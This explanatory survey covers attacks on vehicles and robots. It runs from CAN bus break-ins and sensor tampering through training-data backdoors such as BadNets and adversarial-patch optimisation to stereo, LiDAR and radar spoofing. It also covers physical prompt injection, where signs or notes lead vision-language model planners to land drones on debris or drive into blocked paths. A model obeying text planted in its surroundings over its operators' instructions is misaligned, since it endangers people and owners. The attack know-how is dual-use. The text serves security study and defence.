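Classic CAN has no way to check who sent a message. Each message starts with an identifier that describes its content. Every computer on the bus receives every message and can send one under any identifier. Yousseef, Satam and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Security*, count at least 30 control computers in a basic car and up to 100 in a luxury model. Manufacturers usually spread these over several buses connected by a gateway, a computer that controls which messages pass between them.

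### How people have broken into cars

In 2010, researchers from the University of California San Diego and the University of Washington plugged a laptop into a car and disabled its brakes. An obvious objection was that anyone with that much access could cut the brake lines. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, the same group (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) acknowledged that the need for physical access had "justifiably been viewed as unrealistic", and looked for ways to attack a car from outside.

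They sorted these into three classes. In indirect physical entry, the attacker never touches the car but corrupts something that the owner or a mechanic will connect to it. Short-range wireless entry requires being near the car, while long-range entry can work from anywhere with a signal. The group found working attacks in every class, through mechanics' tools, CD players, Bluetooth and the cellular connection. From there they could send control messages on the car's internal network. The work showed that an attacker could reach that network remotely, but the test car had no self-driving system, so the work couldn't show what an attacker might do to a camera frame.

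The best-known demonstration came in 2015, when Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system. gHale (2026), in *Cloudy View of Auto’s Weak Spot*, describes them as controlling the steering, brakes and accelerator. The steering responded only when the Jeep was in reverse. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, as Öz (2026) recounts in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*. The Jeep's network layout helped them a great deal because, according to Yousseef and colleagues, the entertainment unit was connected to the bus that served the engine and the anti-lock brakes. The attack reached control messages and didn't need to falsify sensor readings.

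Car thieves have used the CAN bus too. In 2022, thieves in London stole a Toyota RAV4 from Ian Tabor, a security researcher. Tabor investigated with Ken Tindell, an automotive engineer, who published the explanation in April 2023. The thieves had pulled at the bodywork to reach the wiring behind a headlight, then attached a device that forged a message indicating that a valid key was present, which unlocked the car and let them start the engine.

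That message was technically a false reading, because the thieves forged a report from the car's key receiver, which hadn't detected a key. In the older relay theft, a thief picks up the radio signal of the real key inside the house and rebroadcasts it next to the car, which requires no access to the wiring. CAN injection is the best evidence that criminals will pay for equipment that attacks a vehicle's internal network. It also required only brief access to the outside of a parked car, far less than "physical access" usually suggests. But the thieves used it on the locks and immobiliser, and had no reason to interfere with driving.

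Hacking contests give a rough idea of how hard other parts of the car are to reach. At Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual event in Tokyo, teams win money for breaking into car equipment using flaws unknown to the makers. In January 2026 they demonstrated 76 such flaws and won a little over a million dollars. Most of the targets were chargers and entertainment units, and none of the winning entries altered data from a driving sensor. The French company Synacktiv earned $35,000 there for taking over a Tesla's entertainment system through its USB connection. At a related contest in Vancouver in 2024, Synacktiv won $200,000 and a car for an attack on a Tesla control computer that gave it control of a CAN bus. The organisers set prizes partly by difficulty and severity, so the gap between these two prizes suggests that entertainment systems are much easier to break into than the networks behind them.

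Newer networks won't necessarily be safer. CAN XL is a faster version of CAN. Manufacturers have barely begun to use it, but its backers expect it to become the main network for driver-assistance systems. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws in the standard, which a team confirmed on commercial hardware set up to mimic a vehicle network. An attacker who controls one computer on the network can intercept and replace messages, or knock another computer offline. CAN XL's basic rules also keep every known weakness of the older versions.

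The team attacked messages on a test bench, so what an attacker could reach in a real car depends on what the carmaker sends over CAN XL. The standard's top speed of about 20 million bits per second is too slow for raw video but easily fast enough for lists of detected objects. One of the attacks makes different computers receive different information. This could defeat a safety monitor that reads the same messages as the steering, because the monitor might receive a harmless command while the steering receives a dangerous one. As Georgia Tech points out, none of these attacks provides a way into the car, so the attacker must already control a computer on the network.

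Reported flaws in automotive software are increasingly found outside the car itself. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 flaws reported from 2022 to 2024. According to gHale, the share found in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled compared with the previous decade. McRae (2026) notes in *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* that it is now more than a third. Nordqvist (2026) cautions in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that reported flaws are not a count of hacked cars. The share could also have risen because more people now look for flaws in cloud services, so the study is better evidence of where flaws are than of how often attackers exploit them.

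A cloud flaw can expose a large number of vehicles at once, but it usually gives limited access to each. In December 2024, it emerged that precise location data from around 800,000 Volkswagen Group electric cars had been open to anyone on the internet for months. The positions came from the cars' satellite receivers, so this was sensor data, but outsiders could only read it. The same year, Sam Curry and other researchers found a flaw in Kia's web systems that let them unlock and start cars knowing only the number plate. The flaw gave them the functions Kia had built for its phone app, which did not include replacing camera frames.

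To go further, an attacker has to get from the cloud or the entertainment system to the driving computer. Tencent's Keen Security Lab showed in 2019 that an attacker can gain full privileges on Tesla's Autopilot computer, which processes the camera images and sends steering commands. Of the attacks on production cars described here, this one came closest to the camera images themselves.

### Robots and drones

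Robots often have much less protection between the network and the camera. Many research robots run the Robot Operating System (ROS), middleware in which programs publish data on named channels and other programs subscribe to them. The original version of ROS doesn't check the identity of publishers or subscribers, so anyone who can reach the network can read the camera channel or publish false images on it. They can also read motor commands and send false ones.

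DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues looked for robots open to the whole internet in *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) and found more than 100 exposed systems. Some were simulators, but others appeared to be real robots. With the owners' permission, they read images from a robot in an American university laboratory and moved it. This result is more complete than any of the car break-ins, because the researchers reached sensor data and controls in one step, without exploiting a software bug. However, the robots were mostly laboratory machines, and the scan would have missed a robot behind an ordinary firewall. ROS 2, the successor to ROS, can authenticate and encrypt its channels, but only if the developer turns this on.

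Commercial robots have had similar problems. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth feature that connects several of Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids to Wi-Fi. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot's main computer, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. A separate notice in February 2026 covered Unitree's Go2 robot dog, which accepted programs from other devices on its local network without checking who had sent them. An attacker with that level of control can generally reach the cameras and may also reach the motors, depending on how the robot divides work between its computers.

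People have already gained this kind of access to household robots. In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities, drove them around and shouted abuse through their speakers. In February 2026, a hobbyist who wanted to steer his own DJI vacuum with a game controller found that DJI's servers also gave him access to about 7,000 other people's vacuums, including live camera video. The Ecovacs attackers could see the camera images and drive the vacuums by remote control, so they didn't need to fool the perception software.

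Drones also have a radio link to the ground. Militants in Iraq recorded video from American Predator drones in 2009 because the military hadn't encrypted the broadcast. They could watch the video but couldn't change it, and intercepting it didn't affect the drone's flight. Leaving a command link unprotected is more dangerous. MAVLink, the message format that many open-source drones use, can sign messages so that the drone rejects commands from unauthorized senders, but signing is optional. If an operator leaves it off, an attacker with a suitable radio can try to command the drone directly, without tampering with its sensors.

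### Experiments that assume a break-in

Few researchers who study false sensor data begin by breaking into a system. Nguyen and colleagues applied their post-compromise model at several points along the frame's path, so their study is useful for comparing those points. They ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack in each run. Steering deviation is the average difference from the normal steering value, on the vehicle's own scale.

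| What the attacker changed | Steering deviation | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | – |
| The steering output, after the neural network | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| Frames, replaced with synthetic images | 0.34 | 0.8% |
| Frames, with random noise added | 0.20 | 1.2% |
| Frames, with a pattern computed on the spot in ten steps | 0.42 | 68.5% |
| Timing, by discarding frames | 0.08 | 74.8% |
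| The road, with projected lane lines | 0.27 | None |

The researchers warn that the attacks have different aims, so the figures don't rank them by severity. The largest figure, for altered outputs, is also the least certain. Steering deviation varied so much between runs that the 95% confidence interval is 0.23 to 1.22, and this was the only attack whose effect on steering the researchers didn't mark as statistically significant. These runs therefore don't show that altering commands is twice as effective as replacing frames.

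Computing the pattern on the spot meant that the vehicle's processor had to run the attack and the driving software together. Each frame took about 35 times as long as usual, a delay that a simple timer would detect. Discarding frames barely affected the steering, but the vehicles were slow, and I expect the same attack would matter more on a road. If the frame rate falls from 30 to about 7.5 a second, a vehicle at 2 metres a second travels 27 centimetres between frames, while a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 2 metres.

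The projector attack required no break-in, yet it changed the steering values almost as much as replacing the camera frames did. On a vehicle with a single camera and no defences, onboard access may therefore add less than the difficulty of gaining it suggests. However, steering values are only a proxy for danger, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure the vehicle's path or whether it left its lane.

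An attacker who can reach the camera cable can alter the images without breaking into the computer. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, put a small circuit board between a USB camera and the computer that detected objects in its images. The board adds the same precomputed pattern to every frame. This pattern misleads the detector on most images, so the board can reuse it without the delay of computing a new one for each frame. Depending on how they compute it, the pattern makes the detector either report many objects that don't exist or miss real ones.

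Wu and colleagues present the board as a compromise between posters, which work only from certain distances and angles, and digital changes to the image, which normally require breaking into the system. The board needs no break-in, but the attacker must have physical access to the machine and full knowledge of the detector's weights. These requirements are hard for a stranger at the roadside to meet, but easier for a mechanic or a supplier. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that the interception happens before the computer's operating system handles the data. Antivirus software on the computer would therefore not detect it.

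Attackers can also tamper with sensor data late in processing. Some defences use an extra neural network to inspect incoming images for adversarial patterns. In *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021) simulated malware that adds the pattern inside the accelerator, the chip that runs the main network, after the image has passed inspection. They used simulated hardware, not a vehicle, but in any system a check on the data can't catch changes made after it.

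### Why not command the brakes directly?

These experiments are open to the same objection as the 2010 laptop attack. Attackers who can rewrite the camera's images could presumably command the brakes, so falsifying the images seems unnecessary.

An attacker who controls the driving computer has little need to falsify the sensor data. Keen Security Lab researchers steered a Tesla with a game controller after taking control of its Autopilot computer. On the research vehicles, an attacker can change the neural network's output by changing a couple of numbers, without knowing how the network works. Fooling the network through its input requires either a convincing fake road or a carefully computed pattern.

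The objection is weaker when the car separates its networks. An attacker with a board on the camera cable, or with control of the software inside the camera, may have no route to the brakes. The brake controller may also reject commands from any computer except the driving computer, or commands outside certain limits. Miller and Valasek ran into such a limit when they could not steer the Jeep at speed. A gateway that blocks forged brake commands must still let camera images through, because the car needs them to drive. If the false image works, the car's own planner issues the braking command, which passes every check on its origin.

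But separation also makes the image attack harder. An attacker confined to one camera link can't read the LiDAR data or adjust the other sensors to match, so the car may detect the mismatch.

Deniability is another possible reason to attack images rather than commands. A braking command that no planner issued is strong evidence of tampering, whereas a pedestrian missing from the list of detections could look like an ordinary perception error. This advantage depends on what the car records. On the research vehicles, noise and blur were visible in the saved frames, while altered commands left the frames looking normal. A car that stores its images might therefore preserve better evidence of an image attack than of a command attack. If it stores only the detections, the attacker has a better chance of escaping notice. Deniability is a plausible motive, but no study cited here tested whether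 investigators could tell tampering from ordinary error.

An attacker might also use onboard access only to read the victim's live LiDAR scan, without changing it. This would supply the data that a remote FLAT attacker lacks.

A post-compromise study should therefore specify which parts of the machine the attacker has not reached. Nguyen and colleagues let their attacker change both images and commands, so their experiments measure the damage from each but can't show why an attacker who could change either would choose the images.

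### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also interfere before the car is built. In *training-data poisoning*, the attacker adds or relabels examples in the data developers use to train a model, so that the model learns something harmful. The most relevant form for vehicles is a *backdoor*, where the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this with road signs in *BadNets* (2017). They trained a detector on images that included stop signs with a small sticker, which were labelled as speed-limit signs. The detector performed normally on ordinary signs but misread more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker. The backdoor partly survived retraining on Swedish signs, and accuracy fell by 25% on average when the sticker was present.

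An attacker who poisons the model breaks in at the developer instead of the car. After that, the attacker only needs a sticker to trigger the weakness, and could use it against every car that runs the model. An ordinary adversarial patch exploits weaknesses already in the model, while a poisoner creates the weakness and knows in advance what will trigger it. Protecting the car's internal networks doesn't prevent this, because the manufacturer installs the poisoned model.

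Getting the examples into the training data is the difficult part. Gu and colleagues controlled the training, as a dishonest contractor might. An outsider could park a stickered sign where a company's cars collect data, but couldn't choose its label, and the company might never use the recording. Public datasets and downloaded models are easier to tamper with, and a small robotics firm is more likely to depend on them than Waymo is. Developers can reduce the risk by recording where each example came from and checking samples of the labels. But a rare trigger is hard to find by testing because the model performs normally on tests that don't include it.

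### What onboard defences leave open

*Message authentication* addresses CAN's inability to check senders. The sender computes a short tag

t = MAC(K, m, n)

from a secret key K, the message m and a counter n that changes each time. A receiver with the same key repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. The counter stops an attacker from replaying an old message. Space is tight, because a classic CAN message holds only 8 bytes of data. One standard arrangement uses 3 bytes for the tag and 1 for the counter, which leaves 4 for the content. A random guess at a 3-byte tag succeeds once in 2²⁴ attempts, or about 17 million.

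Message authentication would have stopped a thief's device that lacked the key, but not a hijacked computer that holds it, because that computer can compute valid tags for false readings. If several computers share one key, any of them can also impersonate the others. *Caiba* (Wagner, Basels and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifying the actual sender with a separate device on the bus. The device checks where each message came from and alters the tag during transmission, so that receivers see a valid tag only if the sender is genuine. This does not verify that a genuine sender's readings are true. Authentication also does not prevent an attacker from flooding the bus or forcing a computer offline.

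Gateways limit how far a break-in spreads. gHale quotes Srijita Basu, one of the Gothenburg researchers, advising manufacturers to keep the systems that control the vehicle strictly apart from entertainment and other connected systems. But gateways have to let some messages through, and in the RAV4 theft the gateway passed on the forged key message because genuine ones took the same route. Gateways can also have flaws, and Synacktiv broke into Tesla's at a contest in 2023. Physical separation is also becoming less clear-cut as manufacturers move functions that once had their own computers onto shared chips. *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (2025) maps known flaws to the software layers on such chips, which helps show where one compromised function might affect another.

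Signed updates stop an attacker from installing altered software through the normal update process. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key, and the car installs it only if the signature is valid. Keen Security Lab's 2016 attack on a Tesla Model S depended partly on replacing software in the gateway, and Tesla responded by requiring signatures. A validly signed update can still be unsafe. An attacker who steals the key or infects the manufacturer's build system can send malicious updates with valid signatures. Old versions with known flaws also have valid signatures, so the car must refuse to install them. Signing also doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in properly signed software while it is running.

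Authenticated sensor links apply the same idea to the camera cable. The camera tags its image data, and the driving computer rejects frames with missing, wrong or outdated tags. This would stop Wu and colleagues' board, unless the attacker also extracted the camera's key. Tagging takes dedicated hardware, because the camera has to process hundreds of millions of bits a second without delaying the frames. The tags protect the data only from when the camera computes them until the computer checks them. Electromagnetic interference can corrupt the reading before it is tagged, so that the camera attaches a valid tag to a false image, and malware on the driving computer can change the image after the check.

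## Objects, markings and text placed in the scene

The defences inside the car don't protect against a doctored stop sign, because the camera's image of it is genuine. An outsider only has to put something misleading in view of the car's sensors, such as a computed pattern, plain stripes, a written note or a traffic cone.

### How to compute an adversarial patch

An *adversarial patch* is a printed or displayed pattern computed to make a perception model make mistakes. Brown, Mané and colleagues described the standard method in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They photographed a banana on a table, and an image classifier labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a small printed sticker next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

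To compute such a pattern, the attacker pastes a first attempt into a training image, checks how much probability the model gives to the desired answer, and uses the gradient to raise it. A pattern tuned to a single image usually fails on the next one, so the attacker optimises an average over many images:

p̂ = arg maxₚ E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))], with x ∼ X, l ∼ L, t ∼ T

The pattern is p, and p̂ is the best one found. The image x is drawn from a set of scenes X, the position l from a range of positions L, and the transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, from a range of transformations T. The function A transforms the pattern and pastes it into the image at that position. Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability the model gives to ŷ, the answer the attacker wants, and E is the average over these random choices. To hide a real object, the attacker instead minimises the probability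 that the model detects it.

Researchers call this averaging *expectation over transformation*. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it and used it to make solid objects that fool classifiers from many angles. For an attack on a car, T would cover the distances, viewing angles and lighting that the attacker expects as the car approaches.

Because the optimisation averages the logarithm of the success probability, it heavily penalises a pattern that almost always fails at one distance. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one pattern works with probability 0.98 at two distances and 0.01 at a third, while another works with probability 0.6 at all three. The first has the higher average probability, 0.66 against 0.6, but the second has the higher average logarithm, −0.51 against −1.55, so the optimisation ranks the second higher. This suits an attacker whose target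 will pass through all three distances.

Patterns that work across many scenes and models are larger or less effective than narrowly targeted ones. Brown and colleagues needed a much larger patch to fool an unfamiliar model in any scene than other researchers had needed to fool a known model on one image. Their printed patch had some effect on a commercial phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

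Some researchers expected detectors to be harder to fool than classifiers. A classifier must choose one label for the whole image, so a very conspicuous pattern can outweigh everything else in it. For example, a sticker placed beside a banana can make a classifier label the image a toaster. A detector labels each object separately, so it would probably report a toaster where the sticker is and still find the banana. An attacker who wants to hide a car from a detector therefore usually has to put the pattern on the car.

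### Why a fixed pattern weakens as the car moves

An object of width w at distance d appears about f·w/d pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide covers about 23 pixels from 32 metres away and about 62 pixels from 12 metres. An attacker at the junction has to keep the car from braking between those two distances. Over that stretch, the sign's area in the image grows sevenfold, the sign moves towards the edge of the image, and the camera views it from a steeper angle. Fine details that the model can detect at 12 metres may blur together at 32.

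Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how far the viewpoint can change before a patch stops working. They built three-dimensional reconstructions of real places from photographs, attached a fixed patch to an object in each, and rendered the scene from different distances and angles. They call the set of viewpoints from which the attack succeeds its *operational envelope*. In 28 driving scenes from Waymo's public dataset and 59 scenes of everyday objects, patches that worked from the viewpoint they were designed for often had a narrow envelope. The shape of the envelope also depended on the model under attack.

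To check the method, the researchers photographed real patches in seven places. Success rates in the reconstructions agreed with those in the photographs 99.3% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the usual shortcut of pasting a distorted patch into a flat image. For close views from the side, the shortcut could predict high success for patches that almost never worked. Older studies that rely on it may therefore overstate how well a patch works in the last few metres before a car passes.

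An attack that causes a misreading may still fail if the misreading is too brief. Trackers combine detections over several frames, so one or two misread frames may have no effect. Most of the attacks described below are designed to overcome this.

### Signs and road surfaces

In the best-known example of an altered sign, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign in 2018, and a classifier read it as a speed-limit sign in about 85% of the frames they tested from a moving car. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves and had full knowledge of it. They also gave it images already cropped to the sign, whereas a real car has to find the sign first. Of the 14 physical attacks on cameras that Li and colleagues list in their survey, eight assume this kind of full, or white-box, knowledge.

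An attacker who alters a road sign can use any busy junction where cars read signs in real time instead of taking them from a map. But every driver and road crew there can also see the altered sign. Stickers might pass for graffiti, but this only delays their removal.

Road surfaces give the attacker more room. Takami Sato and colleagues showed in 2021 that a patch made to look like dirt could make openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, steer out of its lane. They had full knowledge of the model. When optimising the patch, they simulated how the car's drift in earlier frames would change its view of the road in later ones. In 80 scenarios taken from real drives, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time and took less than a second on average, faster than most drivers react.

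Road markings can mislead a car without such a computation. Keen Security Lab, the group that took over Tesla's Autopilot computer, also reported in 2019 that a few small stickers on the road made a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane. Its software apparently detected them as a lane line. The test is stronger evidence than most patch studies because it used a commercial car, but it took place on a controlled site and the software is now years old.

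### A parked car that seems to move

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) exploits the changing viewpoint of an approaching car, which normally makes an attack harder. The researchers computed a paint pattern for a vehicle that makes the victim's detector place it slightly closer to the victim's lane in each frame as the victim's car approaches and the angle changes. To the tracker, these shifts look like smooth sideways movement. The prediction software extends that movement into a path that cuts in front of the victim, and the planner brakes.

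The optimisation rewards displacement towards the victim's path and penalises uneven steps, because a bounding box that moves erratically would look like noise. It also keeps the detection's size, orientation and confidence close to normal. Over three frames, the apparent shift averaged 12, 29 and 52 centimetres.

Ju and colleagues tested the pattern on 220 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, with three camera-only detectors and two versions of the software behind them. On scenes they had not used to compute the pattern, it caused hard braking in 55% of cases with one version and 62% with the other. The highest rate in the study, 87.5%, was for scenes involving vans (seven out of eight), and the researchers had used those same scenes to compute the pattern.

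In these figures, "hard braking" means slowing by at least 3 metres per second squared, the same rate as the gentle stop at the junction. The researchers also selected scenes in which the painted vehicle was in a suitable position and the viewing angle changed enough, so the rates don't apply to a random encounter. They used software to add the pattern to recorded images instead of painting a real car, so the victim's braking couldn't change what its cameras recorded next.

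The attacker has full knowledge of the detector and supposedly none of the tracking, prediction and planning, but the method uses a planner to find the most harmful direction of false movement, so the attacker would need at least a substitute for the planner. Keeping the detector secret would help the defender a great deal, since a pattern computed on one detector shifted the vehicle by at most 13 centimetres on another, compared with 43 to 68 centimetres on the detector it was made for.

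The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's route and can park on a road where suitable cars pass. Other people would see a car with odd paintwork and have no reason to connect it with a robotaxi braking. Ju and colleagues tested no defences but suggest combining sensors and checking whether the apparent motion is physically consistent. LiDAR seems a natural safeguard, since paint doesn't change where a parked car is.

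### A screen that stays in front

Sun and colleagues avoid most of the change in viewpoint by having the attacker drive just ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the car, which keeps the pattern at roughly the same distance and angle. The attacker prepares patterns in advance, each of which pushes the victim's steering in a certain direction by a certain amount. A rear-facing camera tracks the victim's response, and software switches patterns to correct any error.

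Researchers tried in simulation to divert two driving models to the wrong destination: SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, and TCP, a smaller network. Both drive mainly by camera. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes with each model, but the success rate fell as the false route got longer. On routes with one junction, it succeeded 12 out of 13 times against SimLingo and 13 out of 13 against TCP. With three junctions, it succeeded 10 out of 13 times against both, or about 92% per junction. If that rate held and the junctions were independent, the attack would succeed on about 40% of trips with ten junctions.

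The physical test was much more limited. It used a model car indoors, set to drive straight ahead, with a phone as the screen. One pattern turned the car's steering left by about 20 degrees on average, and another turned it right by 13 degrees. The test shows that a displayed pattern can steer a real camera-driven vehicle, but not that it can divert one from its route, because the model car was not following a route.

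They also tested one defence, a filter that smooths the parts of each image with unusually sharp detail. It gave little protection. Complete hijacks fell from 13 of 14 routes to 9, but on the four routes where the filter prevented a complete hijack, the victim still followed 98 to 99% of the false route before drifting off near the end. The attackers hadn't adjusted their patterns to the filter, so an attacker who did might do better still.

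In the black-box test, patterns computed on one version of TCP made two other versions follow 79 to 100% of the false route. The versions are closely related, so the result is better evidence about an attacker whose copy of the model is one update out of date than about an attacker who knows nothing about the model.

To prepare, this attacker needs street images and a map of the city, and the victim's model or something close to it. They must then stay directly in front of the victim for the whole trip. Heavy rain and a strong reflection at sunset each defeated the attack on the route where the researchers varied the weather. Other drivers might take the screen for advertising, but the passenger could notice the wrong turn on a phone map, and a robotaxi company could detect it automatically by comparing the car's position with its planned route. Sun and colleagues recommend such checks but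 didn't test them.

### Two pedestrians and a flower

In *Dynamic Deception*, two pedestrians wear flower-patterned T-shirts that together imitate a stop sign. They keep the pattern in view by walking beside the car, one slightly behind the other so that the two halves line up in the camera's image.

Movement made a difference: the pair succeeded in 5 of 10 runs when they moved and in none when they stood still. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

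The evidence that the computed pattern made any difference is weaker. The car stopped in 5 of 10 runs with the pattern, 3 of 10 with an ordinary picture of the flower (a red camellia), and 1 of 10 with blank T-shirts. Ten runs are too few to separate 5 from 3, or even 5 from 1. By the same statistical test, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the first about 65% of the time and one as large as the second about 14% of the time.

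The computed pattern fooled the surrogate model, YOLOv5, in 33% of images, while the plain flower fooled it in less than 1%. But on the driving model, the plain flower produced a higher ratio of stop-sign to pedestrian detections than the computed pattern did. The optimisation seems to have found a weakness of YOLOv5, while the driving model responded mostly to something red and roundish near a junction.

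The driving model in these runs was SimLingo. The researchers chose it from 27 available models because it was the only one that stopped properly for stop signs, so a false stop sign would presumably have had little effect on the other 26. They used Transfuser++ only for its benchmark dataset, which guided the camera settings.

The attackers must know a junction where the car will pass at walking pace and roughly where its camera is. Bystanders would see two people in flowery shirts keeping up with a car, which would look odd but not very alarming. The study tested no defences. The worst outcome it measured was an unnecessary stop, which two pedestrians can cause more reliably by stepping into the road.

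### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

Some attacks exploit the way a sensor measures and involve no trained pattern at all. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. It finds the same point in both images and calculates the distance from how far the point has shifted between them:

Z = f·B/δ

where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the lenses and δ the shift in pixels, called the *disparity*. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones.

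The calculation depends on matching the right points. On a surface with identical stripes, each stripe in the left image matches several in the right image equally well. Suppose, for illustration, that f·B is 120, so an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, disparities of 8 and 16 pixels fit just as well, which would put the object at 15 or 7.5 metres.

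Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that an attacker can control which wrong distance a stereo camera measures. They attribute this to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated. With the ZED2, a popular commercial camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They found similar weaknesses in two traditional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo with LiDAR.

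The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test of the attack on a real car with a widely used driving framework. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of the vehicle then appeared closer than it was. Half a second of false depth was enough to trigger emergency braking. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h.

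A car must brake promptly for anything that suddenly appears close, so a false alarm has to last only half a second, compared with the second and a half that a hiding attack needs at the junction. Making a real obstacle look 20 metres farther away could be more dangerous, but the braking test doesn't show that an attacker can sustain the error long enough to cause a crash.

The attacker would need to know something about the camera's geometry, which a buyer of the same model can measure. They also need to be on the victim's path with a patterned surface or a projector. They don't need the weights of a neural network. Anyone nearby could see the pattern, but a striped board looks harmless.

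Existing defences didn't work, so Bhupathiraju and colleagues developed one that detects when several matches are equally good and suppresses the resulting doubtful depth values. The University of Florida describes separate versions for traditional algorithms and for neural networks. The defence is also useful when nobody is attacking the stereo camera, because fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error by accident.

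### Shapes and reflectors for LiDAR and radar

Paint has much less effect on LiDAR and radar than on cameras, because LiDAR and radar respond to shape and material. A laser pulse that hits a mirror at an angle bounces away, so the LiDAR records either nothing or the next object the pulse hits, which it puts in the wrong place. A tilted metal plate likewise sends little radar energy back to the car. Three plates that meet at right angles return so much energy that a small object can look like a large one to the radar.

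An attacker who knows the LiDAR detector can also compute a misleading shape by optimising an object's surface in the same way as a picture's colours. In 2020, James Tu and colleagues designed a single object that might pass for luggage. When they added it to a car's roof in recorded data, it hid the car from a LiDAR detector about 80% of the time.

However, a car hidden from the detector still appears in the point cloud. The object on its roof adds points, and the LiDAR still records the car's body, so a planner like Autoware's could still brake. A large mirror is more worrying in this respect because it can remove the points.

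Objects can also mislead a car about movement. Ju and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Lou and colleagues placed objects near a parked vehicle. The objects distorted the box that the LiDAR detector drew around the vehicle, and the error carried through tracking into the prediction of where the vehicle would go. Camouflage creates the same illusion, so LiDAR doesn't fully protect against an attacker who can arrange both the paint and the surroundings. That attacker would have to know where to place each object based on the direction from which the victim approaches.

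*MetaWave*, a 2023 study of attacks on radar, used passive tags made from inexpensive materials to change the distance, angle or speed that a radar measured. The tags could also make objects vanish or create false ones. They transmit nothing, so a defence that looks for foreign radio signals won't find them. The tests measured errors in radar readings, and an attack on a car would still have to get past tracking and any other sensors. Objects built to defeat several sensors at once are a separate and harder problem.

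### Written instructions for robots

Vision-language models can read, so an attacker can influence a robot that uses one by placing written words where the robot will see them. Engineers use these models to plan a robot's actions because they can handle unfamiliar situations, such as a handwritten sign at roadworks. But the model receives the text in the scene along with its owner's instructions, and it may follow the text instead. Researchers call this attack *prompt injection*, a term they took from attacks on chatbots.

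Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, studied signs that redirect drones and cars. The attacker can't see inside the model but can query it beforehand, and knows the robot's task and its developer's standing instructions. The method searches for the sign's wording and colours. The researchers tested it on a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing, a drone searching for a particular police car, and a driving system. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted on images not used to design the sign.

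| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Search for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL, a much smaller model with public weights, appears more resistant, partly because it is less reliable even without an attack. It chose the harmful action in a third of the driving images with no sign present, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better reading. If they are right, improving a model's perception can make it more vulnerable to these signs unless its decision-making improves too.

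In the landing task, a sign designed for one image fooled GPT-4o 84% of the time on that image and 48% of the time on new ones. Designing a sign for many images at once lowered the success rate on the images used to design it to about 73%, but raised the rate on new images to about 71%.

In a simulation of the whole flight, a sign led the drone to land on a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always selected the clear roof. The researchers also put printed signs in front of a small robot car whose path was blocked by another vehicle. Given photographs from the robot's camera, GPT-4o selected driving on in 88 to 93% of cases with a sign, against 4% without one. These rates measure decisions, not collisions. In one case, the model's response included a warning that moving forward might cause a collision, but recommended it anyway because the sign suggested it was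 safe.

The police-car task differs slightly from the others because the sign was a false label on a decoy car, not an instruction. Such a label might also fool a human officer. The attack required the attacker to know exactly which car the drone was looking for.

Unlike a computed patch, a written sign is obvious to anyone who can read it. Burbano and colleagues found that signs in Chinese, Spanish or a mix of Spanish and English also worked, so an attacker could use a language that fewer bystanders understand. An attacker who owns the roof or uses a removable display can also remove the message afterwards. The researchers discuss filters and better training but tested no defences.

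Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a robot arm's workspace with a printed note on the table and asked three models where the arm should put a piece of fruit, without moving the arm. They wrote 20 notes and ran 5,670 trials. Some trials used a harmless greeting, which never caused an error.

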